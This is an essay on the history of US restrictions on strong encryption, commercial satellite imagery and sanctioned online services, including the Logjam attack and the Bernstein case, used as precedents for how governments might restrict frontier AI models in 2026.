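Controls on cryptography, the science of keeping messages secret, are a close precedent for controls on AI models. Both technologies take the form of software with civilian and military uses, and the NSA and the Commerce Department, which now handle frontier AI, helped run cryptography policy. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption for about 50 years, then dropped most of the restrictions between September 1998 and January 2000. While the restrictions were in place, officials also tried to review research before publication and to keep spare keys to private conversations, but neither effort lasted.

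### Pressure on researchers, 1977 to 1984

For decades after 1945, governments and armies were almost the only users of cryptography. In the 1970s university researchers published public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a key, and IBM helped produce a standard cipher for civilian use. The NSA, which protects the US government's messages and reads those of other governments, worried that open research might show foreign governments that their own codes were weak, or teach them how to attack American ones.

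The National Security Agency (NSA) first tried to gain control of research funding. According to a U.S. congressional committee report from December 1980, two NSA officials visited the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, in April 1977 and suggested that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over all cryptographic work. NSF staff had looked for such a directive two years earlier and found none. The committee found no legal basis for the claim either. It also rejected the idea that private work on cryptography was "born classified", or secret from the moment of conception, as the government says of nuclear weapons data.

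Later in 1977 an NSA employee, giving only his home address, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers to warn that papers at a coming conference might break arms export law. The NSA denied any part in the letter, and a Senate committee found that he had acted on his own. The conference went ahead, but professors presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities would provide legal backing. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) also describes how the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a Wisconsin professor, to keep an encryption device secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. After protests, the office lifted the order in June 1978, about two months after imposing it.

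In a May 1978 memorandum, the Justice Department told the president's science adviser that the arms export rules were unconstitutional where they stopped private scientists from publishing cryptographic ideas (cited in Pierce, 1984, *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*).

The NSA then asked for a negotiated solution. A group of mathematicians, computer scientists and university administrators rejected compulsory review of papers and in 1981 proposed a voluntary system. Authors would send a manuscript to the NSA when they sent it to a journal. The agency would return it promptly and, as far as it could, explain any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Nobody had to take part or accept the result. Davida, a member of the group,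 dissented because he thought a voluntary system could lead to a compulsory one.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers, objected to two, and settled both cases with the authors. The field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so a substantial share of researchers must have taken part at first. But two years later, Pierce found that researchers had "all but officially ignored" the review system. The NSA threatened to seek stricter laws but never got them, so Davida's fear did not come true.

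Reddy has made a similar prediction about the voluntary AI framework of 2026, and this precedent is only weak evidence against it. In 1981 the NSA was dealing with scattered academics who had tenure and little to lose. When the agency asked for a pause in AI code-breaking research in 2026, it needed the agreement of only three companies, all of which had other business with the government.

### Strong encryption at home, weak encryption abroad

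Export rules gave the government much more influence than its dealings with researchers did. The State Department classed encryption as a munition, alongside tanks and missiles. An exporter needed individual approval, which could take weeks or months, and had to name the final customer. A company that sold software through shops or resellers often didn't know who that was. Officials could refuse a licence even if the customer could easily buy an equivalent product elsewhere.

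Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, trace how this changed. Diffie co-invented public-key cryptography, and both worked for the computer company Sun Microsystems, so they were hardly neutral. They date the last phase from 1992, when the NSA, the Commerce Department and the software company RSA Data Security agreed on quick approval for certain products with keys of up to 40 bits.

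An encryption key is a string of ones and zeros, and the simplest attack is to try every possible string. Each extra bit doubles the work. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a personal computer in 1992 could try them all in about a month. By January 1997, breaking one took 3.5 hours, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*.

Under the export rule, the leading browser of the mid-1990s, Netscape, came in an American version with 128-bit keys and an international version with 40-bit keys. An American shop's server could use either length. If customers in Chicago and Paris each sent it a credit card number, it would use 128 bits with Chicago and 40 bits with Paris. An eavesdropper who could break the Paris connection in 3.5 hours would have needed about 10^23 years to break the Chicago one.

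Even 40-bit keys, which took the NSA hours to break, worried the agency. Its listening equipment had only a fraction of a second to select messages for recording, so weak encryption on a large share of the world's messages would have hampered mass collection.

The rules also weakened security for Americans. A typical US computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Making a stronger version for the home market cost extra and would show foreign customers that theirs was worse, so many companies sold only what they could export. In 1996 a National Research Council committee concluded that export controls had reduced the supply of strong products at home. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models was also a rule about foreigners that affected Americans, because separate products were hard to provide.

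### The weak versions in 2015

The export versions still caused harm 15 years after the rules that created them ended. When a browser connects to a website, the two first agree on a method of encryption. In the 1990s, engineers built weak "export-grade" options into the standard so that products could comply with US law, and many servers still accepted them in 2015. Researchers published two attacks that year that exploited these options. FREAK came first, and Logjam followed within months (Virus Bulletin, *Weak keys and prime reuse make Diffie-Hellman implementations vulnerable*, 2015).

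Logjam requires an attacker who can intercept and alter traffic, for example on a public wireless network. It works in four steps:

1. The browser asks the server for a normal secure connection, and the attacker changes the request to ask for export-grade encryption.
2. The server sends back a 512-bit number with its signature. Numbers of this kind have to be much longer than ordinary keys to be equally secure, and 512 bits is too short. The signature does not cover which grade of encryption the server chose.
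3. The attacker relabels the reply as normal encryption, and the browser accepts it.
4. The attacker calculates the secret behind the short number and can then read or change everything that passes between browser and server.

*Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, the study that introduced Logjam, found that 8.4% of the million most popular websites with secure connections were open to the attack. The researchers needed a week of computing to prepare for each 512-bit number, after which they could break a connection in about a minute. Two such numbers covered 92% of the vulnerable sites. Browser makers responded by blocking connections that used short numbers.

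Few officials in 1992 can have expected that a limit on foreign customers would endanger American websites in 2015. That danger should count in any judgement of the policy, but it could not have influenced the earlier decision to end it.

### PGP and the Clipper chip

While companies were negotiating over key lengths, a programmer named Philip Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email with keys far longer than the rules allowed. PGP spread abroad over the internet, and federal prosecutors investigated him from 1993 until January 1996, then dropped the case without explanation. During the investigation, MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that a computer could easily scan, and the government did not try to stop it. Diffie and Landau suspect that prosecutors dropped the case because they would have had to explain why a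 file was a weapon when the same text on paper was not.

On 16 April 1993 the White House announced a different approach, "a voluntary program", according to the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 1994). Telephones would contain a chip called Clipper, with a strong 80-bit cipher. Two government agencies would each hold half of a spare key to every chip, so that police with legal authority could listen in. The government adopted Clipper as a standard for its own sensitive calls in February 1994 and hoped that companies would follow.

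Few companies adopted the Clipper chip, since customers had little reason to buy encryption that the government could unlock. The computer scientist Matt Blaze then found a flaw that let users keep the strong cipher while disabling the government's access. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, recalls the episode as a warning for the NSA today. The administration eventually gave up on the chip but kept the idea, renaming it "key recovery" and offering easier exports to companies that promised to build in spare keys.

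### Retreat, 1996 to 2000

On 15 November 1996 President Clinton ordered that control over exports of non-military encryption move from the State Department to the Commerce Department. At first this changed little. Some of the State Department's licensing staff moved too, the Justice Department gained a role, and Commerce's usual exemptions for software that was already public or available abroad did not apply to encryption. Putting an encryption program on a website also counted as an export, unless the publisher took precautions to keep foreigners abroad from downloading it.

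For 1997 and 1998, the government offered to let companies export 56-bit products fairly freely if they committed to developing key recovery. In May 1996, the National Research Council had recommended easy export at that strength without requiring key recovery. Thirteen of its committee's 16 members had security clearances, and those 13 concluded that the public could debate the policy properly without classified information. Their conclusion is relevant to the AI framework of August 2026, which the White House has kept from the public.

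The offer did not last its full two years. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, showed that it could break a 56-bit key with equipment costing less than $250,000. In September the government dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products. By then customers wanted 128-bit products, which cost no more to build or run.

The US government also tried to get other countries to adopt its limits. In 1998 the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group, agreed to exempt mass-market encryption from export controls only for keys of up to 64 bits. But each member could apply the agreement as it chose, and European governments became less willing to help after reports about Echelon, a US-led system for intercepting commercial communications.

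On 16 September 1999 the administration announced that it would relax its export controls on encryption. Under the rule of 14 January 2000, key length mostly stopped mattering. Companies could export retail products of any strength after a one-time review, and could ship if they heard nothing within 30 days. Programmers could post source code online if they notified the government. Sales to foreign governments and sales of equipment for large communications networks remained restricted, so the controls still covered the targets the NSA cared about most. In June 2000 the EU ended controls on encryption trade among its members and close partners, and the United States matched the change on 17 July.

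### No ban at home

Throughout these years Americans could legally make, buy or use encryption of any strength inside the United States. Congress came closer to changing that than Diffie and Landau suggest when they write that nobody made a serious effort to get it to do so. In September 1997 the House Intelligence Committee took a bill meant to relax export controls and rewrote it to require that new encryption products sold in the United States give police access to the contents. Another committee rejected a similar proposal that month, and neither became law.

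A few weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for controls on encryption. Neither the Bush administration nor other members of Congress supported him, and he dropped the idea after several weeks. Diffie and Landau attribute this outcome to the intelligence agencies, which had known about the terrorist threat when they accepted the 2000 rules. Companies had also built strong encryption into ordinary commerce by then. Congress did pass sweeping surveillance laws that autumn, so the failure of Gregg's proposal suggests that it is hard to ban a widely used product even after a catastrophe.

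Other democracies went further than the United States. France required official permission to use strong encryption within the country for most of the 1990s, and relaxed the requirement in 1999. A forecaster who counts only American history would miss that democracies sometimes restrict their own citizens in this way.

### Bernstein, Junger and code as speech

Two academics challenged the export rules in court. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, had written a short encryption program called Snuffle. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he could publish it. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence even for his academic paper about it. It dropped the claim about the paper after he sued in 1995.

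Bernstein won in the district court, and on 6 May 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*. Judge Betty Fletcher first asked whether source code is a form of expression. She reasoned that people write it for other people to read, and that a computer can run only the object code made from it. Cryptographers use source code to state ideas precisely, much as economists use graphs. The government argued that code differs from other writing because it makes a machine do something. Fletcher replied that code can have a useful function and still be protected by the First Amendment.

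She then considered the licence requirement. A rule that makes people get permission before they speak is a prior restraint, and American courts presume such rules unconstitutional unless they include strict safeguards. The encryption rules let officials refuse a licence for anything inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, with no more specific test. The rules also set no deadline once a case went to the president, and applicants could not appeal to a court.

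Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting, thought that exporting code was closer to conduct than to speech, because most people who want encryption code want to use it and have no interest in its ideas.

Fletcher called her ruling narrow. She did not decide whether object code counts as speech, or whether a licensing system with clear criteria, deadlines and court review would be lawful. The government had also not argued that publishing Snuffle would directly and immediately endanger the country. Such a danger might have justified a restraint.

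The court withdrew even this ruling on 30 September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the new export rules came out first and the rehearing never took place. Bernstein continued to fight the remaining restrictions. Brausch (2016), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, dates the final decision against him to July 2003. According to OODA Loop's *Cold War encryption laws stand, but not as firmly*, the judge dismissed the case after the government said it would no longer enforce parts of the rules.

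Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code, but would need a licence to export the same chapter in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held unanimously that the First Amendment protects source code. However, the court said the government could still restrict code if it showed that the harm it wanted to prevent was real and that the restriction would reduce it. The court also accepted that national security could outweigh free speech, but sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether it did in Junger's case.

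These cases therefore offer AI developers less protection than people often assume. Nobody writes a model's weights by hand or reads them for their ideas, so they resemble object code more than source code. Fletcher's criticism of the licensing procedure is more useful to a developer, because an is-informed letter, the kind of order Anthropic received, also gives officials wide discretion and sets no end date. But a developer would first have to persuade a court that the order restricted speech at all.

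### Why the government gave way

Foreign competition is the most common explanation for the change in policy. Schneier (1999) recalls in *International Cryptography* that officials first said there were no foreign products, and then, when surveys found hundreds, said they were no good. A 1997 survey counted 656 foreign products and 963 American ones. By June 1999 researchers at George Washington University had found more than 800 foreign products, but they identified only 167 as using strong encryption, so the officials' second argument had some truth in it. Foreign products had existed for years before the policy changed, so they cannot explain why it changed in 1999.

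Commercial pressure fits the timing better. Members of Congress had introduced bills to loosen the controls since 1996, but lacked the votes to override a veto. In 1999 one of these bills had passed five House committees and was headed for a vote of the full House when the administration announced its own change. The administration kept the power to write the rules by acting first. Vice President Al Gore was also running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support.

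The courts probably influenced the terms. The Bernstein ruling came four months before the announcement, and the new rules were especially lenient toward people who posted source code, the group most likely to win in court. But the rules also freed compiled retail software, which neither appeals court had protected.

Open-source software made the old system harder to run, because the government could refuse a licence to Microsoft, but a program written by volunteers in several countries had no single manufacturer to license. The Defense Department also wanted to buy commercial software with good security, and companies would not build that security in if they could not export it. Finally, officials had publicly justified the controls by citing terrorists and drug dealers. Policy then shifted towards the needs of the police, who wanted access to particular suspects' messages, and the intelligence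 agencies lost some of their interest in defending the policy.

Congress and industry most likely determined when the government retreated. By then, foreign products and open-source software had reduced what the NSA stood to lose by giving in, which helps explain why it did.

The NSA may still have thought the policy worthwhile. Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls, concede that the controls "succeeded for forty" of their 50 years. Most of the world's communications stayed readable to the agencies for more than two decades, from the public breakthroughs of the late 1970s to the rule of January 2000. The National Research Council wanted to keep some controls to "buy time" for the agencies to adapt.

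However, the controls were not the only cause of that delay. Encryption was also expensive to install and of little use until other people had it. The main controls had gone by 2000, but most web traffic remained unencrypted for more than a decade afterwards, so the controls could have delayed adoption by at most two decades, and probably by much less. But a government that hopes only to delay a technology may impose controls that it expects to fail eventually, so the failure of cryptography controls is not a reason to think that governments won't try something similar with AI.

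### How long each stage lasted

| Stage | Dates | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy order on Davida's device | About April to June 1978 | About 2 months |
| Voluntary review of papers | From 1981, little used by 1984 | About 3 years |
| Zimmermann investigation | 1993 to January 1996 | About 3 years |
| 40-bit limit for quick approval | 1992 to late 1996, when 56 bits became possible on conditions | About 4 years |
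| Clipper, from announcement to federal standard | April 1993 to February 1994 | 10 months |
| 56-bit exports in return for key recovery | January 1997 to September 1998 | 21 of 24 planned months |
| Commerce controls before the main easing | December 1996 to January 2000 | About 37 months |
| Announcement of the easing to the rule | 16 September 1999 to 14 January 2000 | 120 days |
| Bernstein, from lawsuit to appeal ruling | 1995 to May 1999 | About 4 years |
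| Junger, from lawsuit to appeal ruling | August 1996 to April 2000 | 44 months |
| US limit on citizens' use at home | Never adopted | None in about 50 years |

The export controls lasted about 50 years counting from the early Cold War, or about 23 counting from the public breakthroughs of the 1970s. Both figures include long periods when few civilians wanted encryption, so the controls cost companies little. The strict controls lasted about seven years after the web began to reach the public around 1993.

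Seven years is the most useful figure for AI, because more than a billion people already use AI and any broad restriction would meet commercial resistance from the start. But the figure comes from a single case, and the encryption controls mostly spared American users. A restriction that took frontier models away from Americans would probably meet opposition sooner.

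## How have governments restricted satellite imagery?

Unlike the cryptography rules, limits on satellite images usually apply to every customer, because a picture sold to a newspaper soon reaches everybody else. The United States has licensed private imaging satellites since 1992, and the licences have let it order a company to stop taking or selling pictures, a power known as shutter control. According to *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, the government has never formally used this power. In wartime, officials have bought up the images or asked companies to withhold them.

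### The licence and the shutter

The Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of October 1992 let private companies operate imaging satellites if they held a Commerce Department licence, issued by the department's National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). Licensees had to operate their satellites in a way that preserved national security.

President Clinton set terms for licensing commercial imaging satellites in a March 1994 directive known as PDD-23. His administration wanted American companies to lead a market in which France and Russia were already selling satellite images, so it offered licences for much sharper images than anyone then sold. In return, a company had to keep a record of what its satellites photographed and give the government access to it. The company also had to accept "shutter control", which let the Commerce Secretary limit what it collected or sold if the Defense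 Secretary found a danger to national security or the Secretary of State found one to foreign policy.

According to CJR, a shutter control order is largely protected from a First Amendment challenge because it goes to a satellite company and not to a news publisher, but no court has tested this. American broadcasters argued for years that shutter control was a prior restraint, the kind of rule that the judges in Daniel Bernstein's encryption case condemned. A voluntary request is safer for the government because there is no order for a judge to strike down.

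### Sharper pictures, 1994 to 2021

Licences also limited how sharp an image a company could sell. Resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers, so a smaller number means a sharper picture. The last column shows how many pixels a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide would fill.

| Date | Sharpest ordinary images on sale under US licences | Pixels per car |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 1 m | 8 |
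| December 2000 | 0.5 m, after a 24-hour delay | 32 |
| June 2014 | 0.4 m | 51 |
| February 2015 | 0.25 m | 130 |
| December 2021 | 0.1 m, for one company | 810 |

For years these limits had no practical effect, because no private satellite could take sharper pictures than they allowed. In September 2008, the American company GeoEye launched a satellite that could take pictures at 0.41 m resolution. GeoEye could supply the full-resolution pictures to the US government but had to degrade them to 0.5 m for everyone else. The Commerce Department ended that arrangement in June 2014, after the satellite company DigitalGlobe lobbied for a change.

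This is the closest precedent so far for level 6 on the six-level scale, a standing policy that keeps the public from the best version of a product. It lasted just under six years after it began to matter. Few people noticed, because the public had never had access to that version. A government would find it easier to hold back a new AI model this way than to withdraw one that people already use.

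### The Israel exception

Congress set a stricter limit for images of Israel. The Kyl-Bingaman amendment, part of the defence bill for the 1997 fiscal year, bars American companies from selling any that are sharper than those available from commercial sources elsewhere. The president may extend the limit to other places, but no president has done so.

NOAA set the resolution limit at 2 m, so a car fills two pixels. In practice the limit also covered the Palestinian territories, so Google Earth showed individual cars in neighbouring countries but only a blur in Gaza. Archaeologists and human rights researchers lost a way of recording damage to sites they could not visit.

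Under the amendment, the limit should have loosened as foreign satellites improved. The European company Airbus was selling images at 0.5 m by 2012, but NOAA kept the limit at 2 m. Two Oxford archaeologists, Michael Fradley and Andrea Zerbini, published evidence of the foreign sales in 2018. In July 2020 NOAA accepted that sharper images were readily available and relaxed the limit to 0.4 m. Foreign competition therefore loosened the limit about eight years after its legal justification had ended, and only once outsiders had documented the competition and officials had agreed to look again.

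### The 2020 rule

In May 2020 the Commerce Department rewrote the licensing system around foreign competition. The rule, which took effect that July, sorts satellite systems into three tiers:

1. If companies outside the US licensing system already offer substantially the same images, the licensee faces only the basic conditions that the 1992 Act requires. Officials cannot order it to stop imaging during a crisis.
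2. If only other American licensees offer such images, officials can issue "limited-operations directives", the rule's name for shutter control.
3. If nobody offers such images, officials can also add temporary conditions to the licence. These expire after a year unless the government extends them, and cannot last longer than three years.

A new satellite that takes ordinary photographs at 0.3 m resolution would fall into the first tier, because Airbus already sells images at that resolution. A satellite with 0.1 m resolution would probably start in the third tier. It would move to lower tiers as competitors caught up, and the government would lose powers over it at each step. According to CJR, any restriction under the rule must apply to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary".

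In August 2023, three years after the rule began, the time limit led NOAA to remove 39 temporary conditions from licences in the third tier. The American company Umbra soon published a radar image at 0.16 m resolution, sharper than it had been allowed to sell before. *Eyes Wide Open*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends that the department keep the current rules, which allow companies to sell world-leading imagery.

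The published rules therefore loosened over three decades, with the 1996 amendment restricting imagery of Israel as the main exception. A forecaster who read only those rules in 2023 would have expected public access to satellite imagery to grow every year.

### Buying the pictures, 2001

When the United States began bombing Afghanistan on 7 October 2001, only one commercial satellite, Ikonos, could photograph the country in detail. The Pentagon's mapping agency paid the satellite's owner, the American company Space Imaging, about $1.9 million a month for exclusive rights to its pictures of the area, and renewed the contract once. Newspapers and aid agencies could not buy the pictures for two months.

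In 2001, the Pentagon bought exclusive rights to commercial satellite images of Afghanistan instead of using shutter control, the government's power to restrict imaging. The purchase required no finding by a cabinet secretary and gave news organisations nothing to challenge in court. It was also cheap because there was only one seller. The Pentagon didn't repeat it for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, by which time a second American company was selling sharp images.

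### Switching off Ukraine's accounts, 2025

In March 2025 the US government used its position as a customer to restrict an ally's access to satellite images. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency buys images for the government and shares many of them with partners through an online system. Ukraine had accounts on the system and used the images to follow Russian forces. The agency suspended those accounts after President Trump paused aid to Ukraine and intelligence sharing with it.

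Maxar, which supplied many of the images, could not prevent this because the government owned the rights, but the company could still sell images to Ukraine directly. Washington restored the accounts within about a week, after Ukraine accepted an American ceasefire proposal. CJR reports that the episode led more governments to ask satellite companies about building systems of their own.

The suspension needed no export licence or emergency order because officials closed accounts on a service that the government was paying for. Any foreign ministry or army that uses frontier AI through an American government programme could lose access in the same way, even if the model is open to the public.

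### The Iran war, 2026

The longest and widest restriction began after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Planet Labs, a Californian company whose satellites photograph most of the world's land every day, tightened access in three steps.

On 6 March, the US satellite firm Planet held back new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones for four days. *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (Arana, 2026) reported on 10 March that the company had extended the delay to two weeks and added all of Iran to the area covered. Planet said it had talked to experts inside and outside government, but presented the decision as its own.

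The third step came on 4 April, when Planet told customers that the government had asked every imagery provider to withhold pictures of the area indefinitely (Shakil 2026, Reuters). Planet complied and withheld images taken since 9 March. Its email, quoted by The Wire, described a "managed access model" under which the company would release pictures case by case for urgent needs or in the public interest.

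Vantor, the new name of Maxar's imaging business, however, told Reuters that the government had not contacted it and that it was applying its own long-standing wartime controls, according to The American Bazaar (2026). Planet's email may have overstated how many companies officials approached, or officials may have had no need to ask Vantor because it was already limiting access. Either way, customers of the two largest American providers lost access to the images, though only Planet described a government request.

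By 5 July Planet had restored access to the images taken since 9 March, according to Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* (2026). The company released about 250,000 of them, which showed damage at nearly 800 Iranian military sites. The indefinite hold had lasted about three months, and some form of delay had been in place for about four months.

*US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) relays a New York Times report from November that limits on imagery covered wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, including places where no American forces are officially stationed. On 30 November Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) also listed Gaza and southern Lebanon among the areas that Planet's limits affected. It is unclear how much of this was new and how much remained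 from the spring.

### Why the companies agreed

The law may not have allowed officials to order Planet to restrict its images. Planet's sharpest satellites take pictures comparable to Airbus's, which would put them in the first tier of the 2020 rule. Officials could have argued that no foreign company photographs the whole world daily, but they would have had to win that argument during a war.

The American government could more easily restrict imagery by request because it is the industry's largest customer. Some operators get up to 59% of their revenue from American defence and intelligence agencies, according to MigNews' *США ограничивают доступ к спутниковым снимкам Ирана и зон конфликта* (2026). CJR reports that defence and intelligence work was the fastest-growing part of Planet's business and had expanded by more than half in the previous year. A company in that position would understand,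 without being threatened, that refusing might lose it government business. Planet may also have sincerely wanted to protect soldiers and civilians, as it said.

Similar requests had come before, with less publicity. *Satellite companies are restricting Gaza images* (Semafor, November 2023) reported that Planet and other providers had begun to limit pictures of Gaza after the New York Times used some to locate Israeli tanks. In May 2024 Ukraine announced an agreement with unnamed satellite companies to limit images of its territory. Nathaniel Raymond, who directs Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab, told CJR that the 2026 limits were business as usual and that "the only difference now is that the public knows about it." If he is right, any count of past restrictions is too low.

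### Did withholding the images work?

Officials feared that Iran would use American satellite images to target American forces. The fear was reasonable, since an Iranian drone had killed six American service members at a port in Kuwait at the start of the war. But CJR found no evidence that Iran had used images from an American company. Iran had its own Chinese-built satellite, and on 8 May the United States sanctioned three Chinese firms for supplying Iran with imagery.

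The two-week delay is easier to defend than the indefinite hold. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that two weeks was enough to solve the targeting problem, but he was not sure the indefinite hold solved it. He suspected that the images had embarrassed officials. In the first days of the war, journalists had used satellite images to show that the United States had probably carried out a strike on a school that killed 175 people.

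The blackout failed to hide damage to American bases from either Iran or the American public. An army can use older pictures to see which of its missiles hit and which buildings to attack again, but that is a weak argument for withholding them here, because Iran published its own satellite pictures of the damage. The Washington Post located 128 of these pictures and checked 109 against images from Copernicus, the European Union's public satellite programme (Kelevitch, 2026, *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*). The Post's reporters documented damage to 228 structures and pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites.

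The restriction still hampered researchers a great deal. Copernicus images are much less sharp than Planet's, and Airbus charges in the low hundreds of dollars for a single sharp image. Journalists told CJR that they had to drop investigations. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, said that the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike are the most important for checking official claims. Substitutes that take weeks to assemble arrive too late for that.

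European images were not a fully independent alternative either. Libnanews' *Images satellites* (2026) reported in November that the EU had confirmed restrictions on its own satellite images, and that an investigation had found a 24-hour delay for Gaza and the West Bank. Kelevitch adds that by 13 July the EU's export-control system had delayed images of the Gulf of Oman after a formal diplomatic request from Washington. Foreign suppliers weaken a restriction only if their governments will let them sell. China was willing, and Kevin O'Connell, who has headed the Commerce Department's Office of Space Commerce, says in NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) that the country can easily supply images of the same areas.

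Governments in the Gulf have looked for satellite imagery that Washington cannot cut off. The United Arab Emirates has five radar satellites, the newest three of which entered full operation on 9 June, though it started the project with the Finnish company Iceye before the war. Saudi Arabia signed a defence pact on 7 August with Turkey and Pakistan, which both operate imaging satellites. Kelevitch argues that these countries have replaced dependence on the United States with dependence on Finland, China or Turkey. Their choices resemble those of countries that turned to Chinese open-weight models because they feared losing access to American ones.

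### Wars and the speed of restriction

| Episode | Method | When it began | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan, 2001 | Exclusive purchase | The day the bombing began | About 2 months |
| Gaza, 2023 | Limits by companies | Within a month of the war's start | Unclear |
| Ukraine, 2025 | Suspended accounts | Within days of the pause in aid | About a week |
| Iran, 2026, short delays | Company decision after talks with officials | 6 days after the first strikes | 4 weeks, then replaced |
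| Iran, 2026, indefinite hold | Government request | 35 days after the first strikes | About 3 months |

All of these restrictions followed a sudden change in a war or in American policy towards one, and officials or companies acted within about five weeks. None began with a published rule or a draft for comment. High-resolution commercial images have been on sale since about 2000. Restrictions have arisen during four wars in those 27 years, three of them after October 2023. There is more to restrict now because more companies sell images and more people depend on them.

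This suggests that the chance of a sudden restriction on AI depends heavily on whether the United States is at war. In peacetime, companies can lobby and officials can weigh the cost to American industry. In the first weeks of a war, few executives want to be blamed for a soldier's death, and a government request can succeed with almost no legal support. However, the three companies that paused code-breaking research in 2026 agreed to a similar request without a war.

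The satellite companies were also easier to influence than AI developers are. OpenAI and Anthropic have many private customers, so losing government contracts would hurt them less than it would hurt an operator that earns 59% of its revenue from defence. But the Commerce Department has shown that it will issue a binding order when an AI developer refuses. It has never done this to a satellite company.

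Congress may now give the satellite requests a firmer basis. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a plan to regulate the industry, starting with companies that hold government contracts. Such a plan could require companies to cooperate in wartime as a condition of selling to the government. It would not need a new licensing law, and it would bind the companies with the most to lose by refusing.

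## What do sanctions show about cutting off online services?

The US has used sanctions to stop companies from serving certain people online for longer than governments have restricted access to AI. In the best-known cases, some companies cut off more users than the law required because they could not easily tell which users it covered. Officials then allowed much ordinary use to resume, usually without lifting the sanctions.

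### Why sanctions cover services

Sanctions restrict dealings of any kind, so officials can ban a service without identifying an item that someone exported. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president regulate transactions in property in which a foreigner has an interest after declaring an emergency. The Iran regulations in eCFR, the online Code of Federal Regulations, have covered services as well as goods since 1995. An order of 6 April 2022 lets the Treasury Secretary ban Americans from supplying any category of service to anyone located in Russia, according to OFAC's *Publication of Russian Harmful Foreign Activities Sanctions Regulations Determination* (2024).

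A company in Moscow might pay to use accounting software that runs on a firm's servers in Virginia. BIS long held that such remote use was not an export, but the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, can ban the service.

OFAC can also permit what a sanction forbids. A specific licence covers one applicant, while a general licence is published and covers anyone who meets its terms.

### What the informational-materials exemption protects

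Under the Berman Amendment of 1988, the president may not use IEEPA to stop the import or export of "informational materials", even to or from a hostile country. Congress widened the exemption in 1994 to cover newer media such as television broadcasts (Morgan Lewis, *OFAC Signals Policy Change on Holding Conferences with Sanctioned Speakers*, 2024). It applies to materials in any format, and the statute's examples include films, posters and news wire feeds. An American news site can therefore stay open to readers in Tehran despite US sanctions on Iran.

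The protection is weaker for material made to order. OFAC's rules exclude work that does not fully exist when the parties make their deal. That exclusion was central to *United States v. Amirnazmi*, in which a federal appeals court in 2011 upheld the conviction of a chemical engineer who had sold software to Iranian companies. OFAC's licence for publishing in Iran (also in eCFR) does not allow individualised services such as legal or design advice, even if they are delivered as a document.

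A chatbot's answer is text, like a publication, but the model writes it only after the customer asks. OFAC could therefore treat the answer as made to order and the subscription as a service. No judge ruled on Legion LegalTech's argument that the exemption covers Fable 5's answers. Another court might agree with Legion, because the court in Amirnazmi deferred to OFAC's reading of the statute and the Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024. An open-weight model has a better claim to the exemption than a hosted one, because the file is complete before anyone downloads it.

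### GitHub in Iran, Syria and Crimea

In July 2019 GitHub, Microsoft's site for storing and sharing program code, restricted accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea. Developers there lost their paid accounts and private repositories, which hold code that only chosen people can see. They kept access to public repositories, where most open-source work takes place. GeekWire quoted the chief executive, Nat Friedman, as saying that GitHub had tried to do "no more than what is required by the law".

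Friedman had a fair case. GitHub explained in *Global software collaboration in the face of sanctions* (2019) that sanctions were originally designed for more traditional goods and services, which left digital companies unsure how to comply. Some had blocked sanctioned countries altogether, but GitHub had not.

GitHub still restricted people whom the law did not target. According to its trade policy, it infers users' locations from data such as internet addresses and payment history, so a developer who travels to a sanctioned region may lose services until the trip ends. People flagged by mistake can appeal. GitHub also concluded that the law did not let it return private code to restricted users. Individuals with free accounts could recover their code only by permanently making it public. A freelance programmer in Tehran with a client's confidential code in such an account would have had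 to publish the code or lose access to it.

On 5 January 2021, about 17 months after the restrictions began, GitHub's *Advancing developer freedom* (2021) announced that OFAC had licensed GitHub to offer Iranians all its services, free and paid. The Trump administration was then applying some of the harshest sanctions Iran had ever faced. Access to one service can therefore return even if relations between the US and Iranian governments have not improved.

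Syrian developers had to wait for a general change of policy to regain GitHub's private and paid services. OFAC says President Trump ended the comprehensive sanctions on Syria on 30 June 2025. BIS eased its own rules on 2 September, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Syria*, and GitHub then restored the services, more than six years after withdrawing them. Crimea is still restricted.

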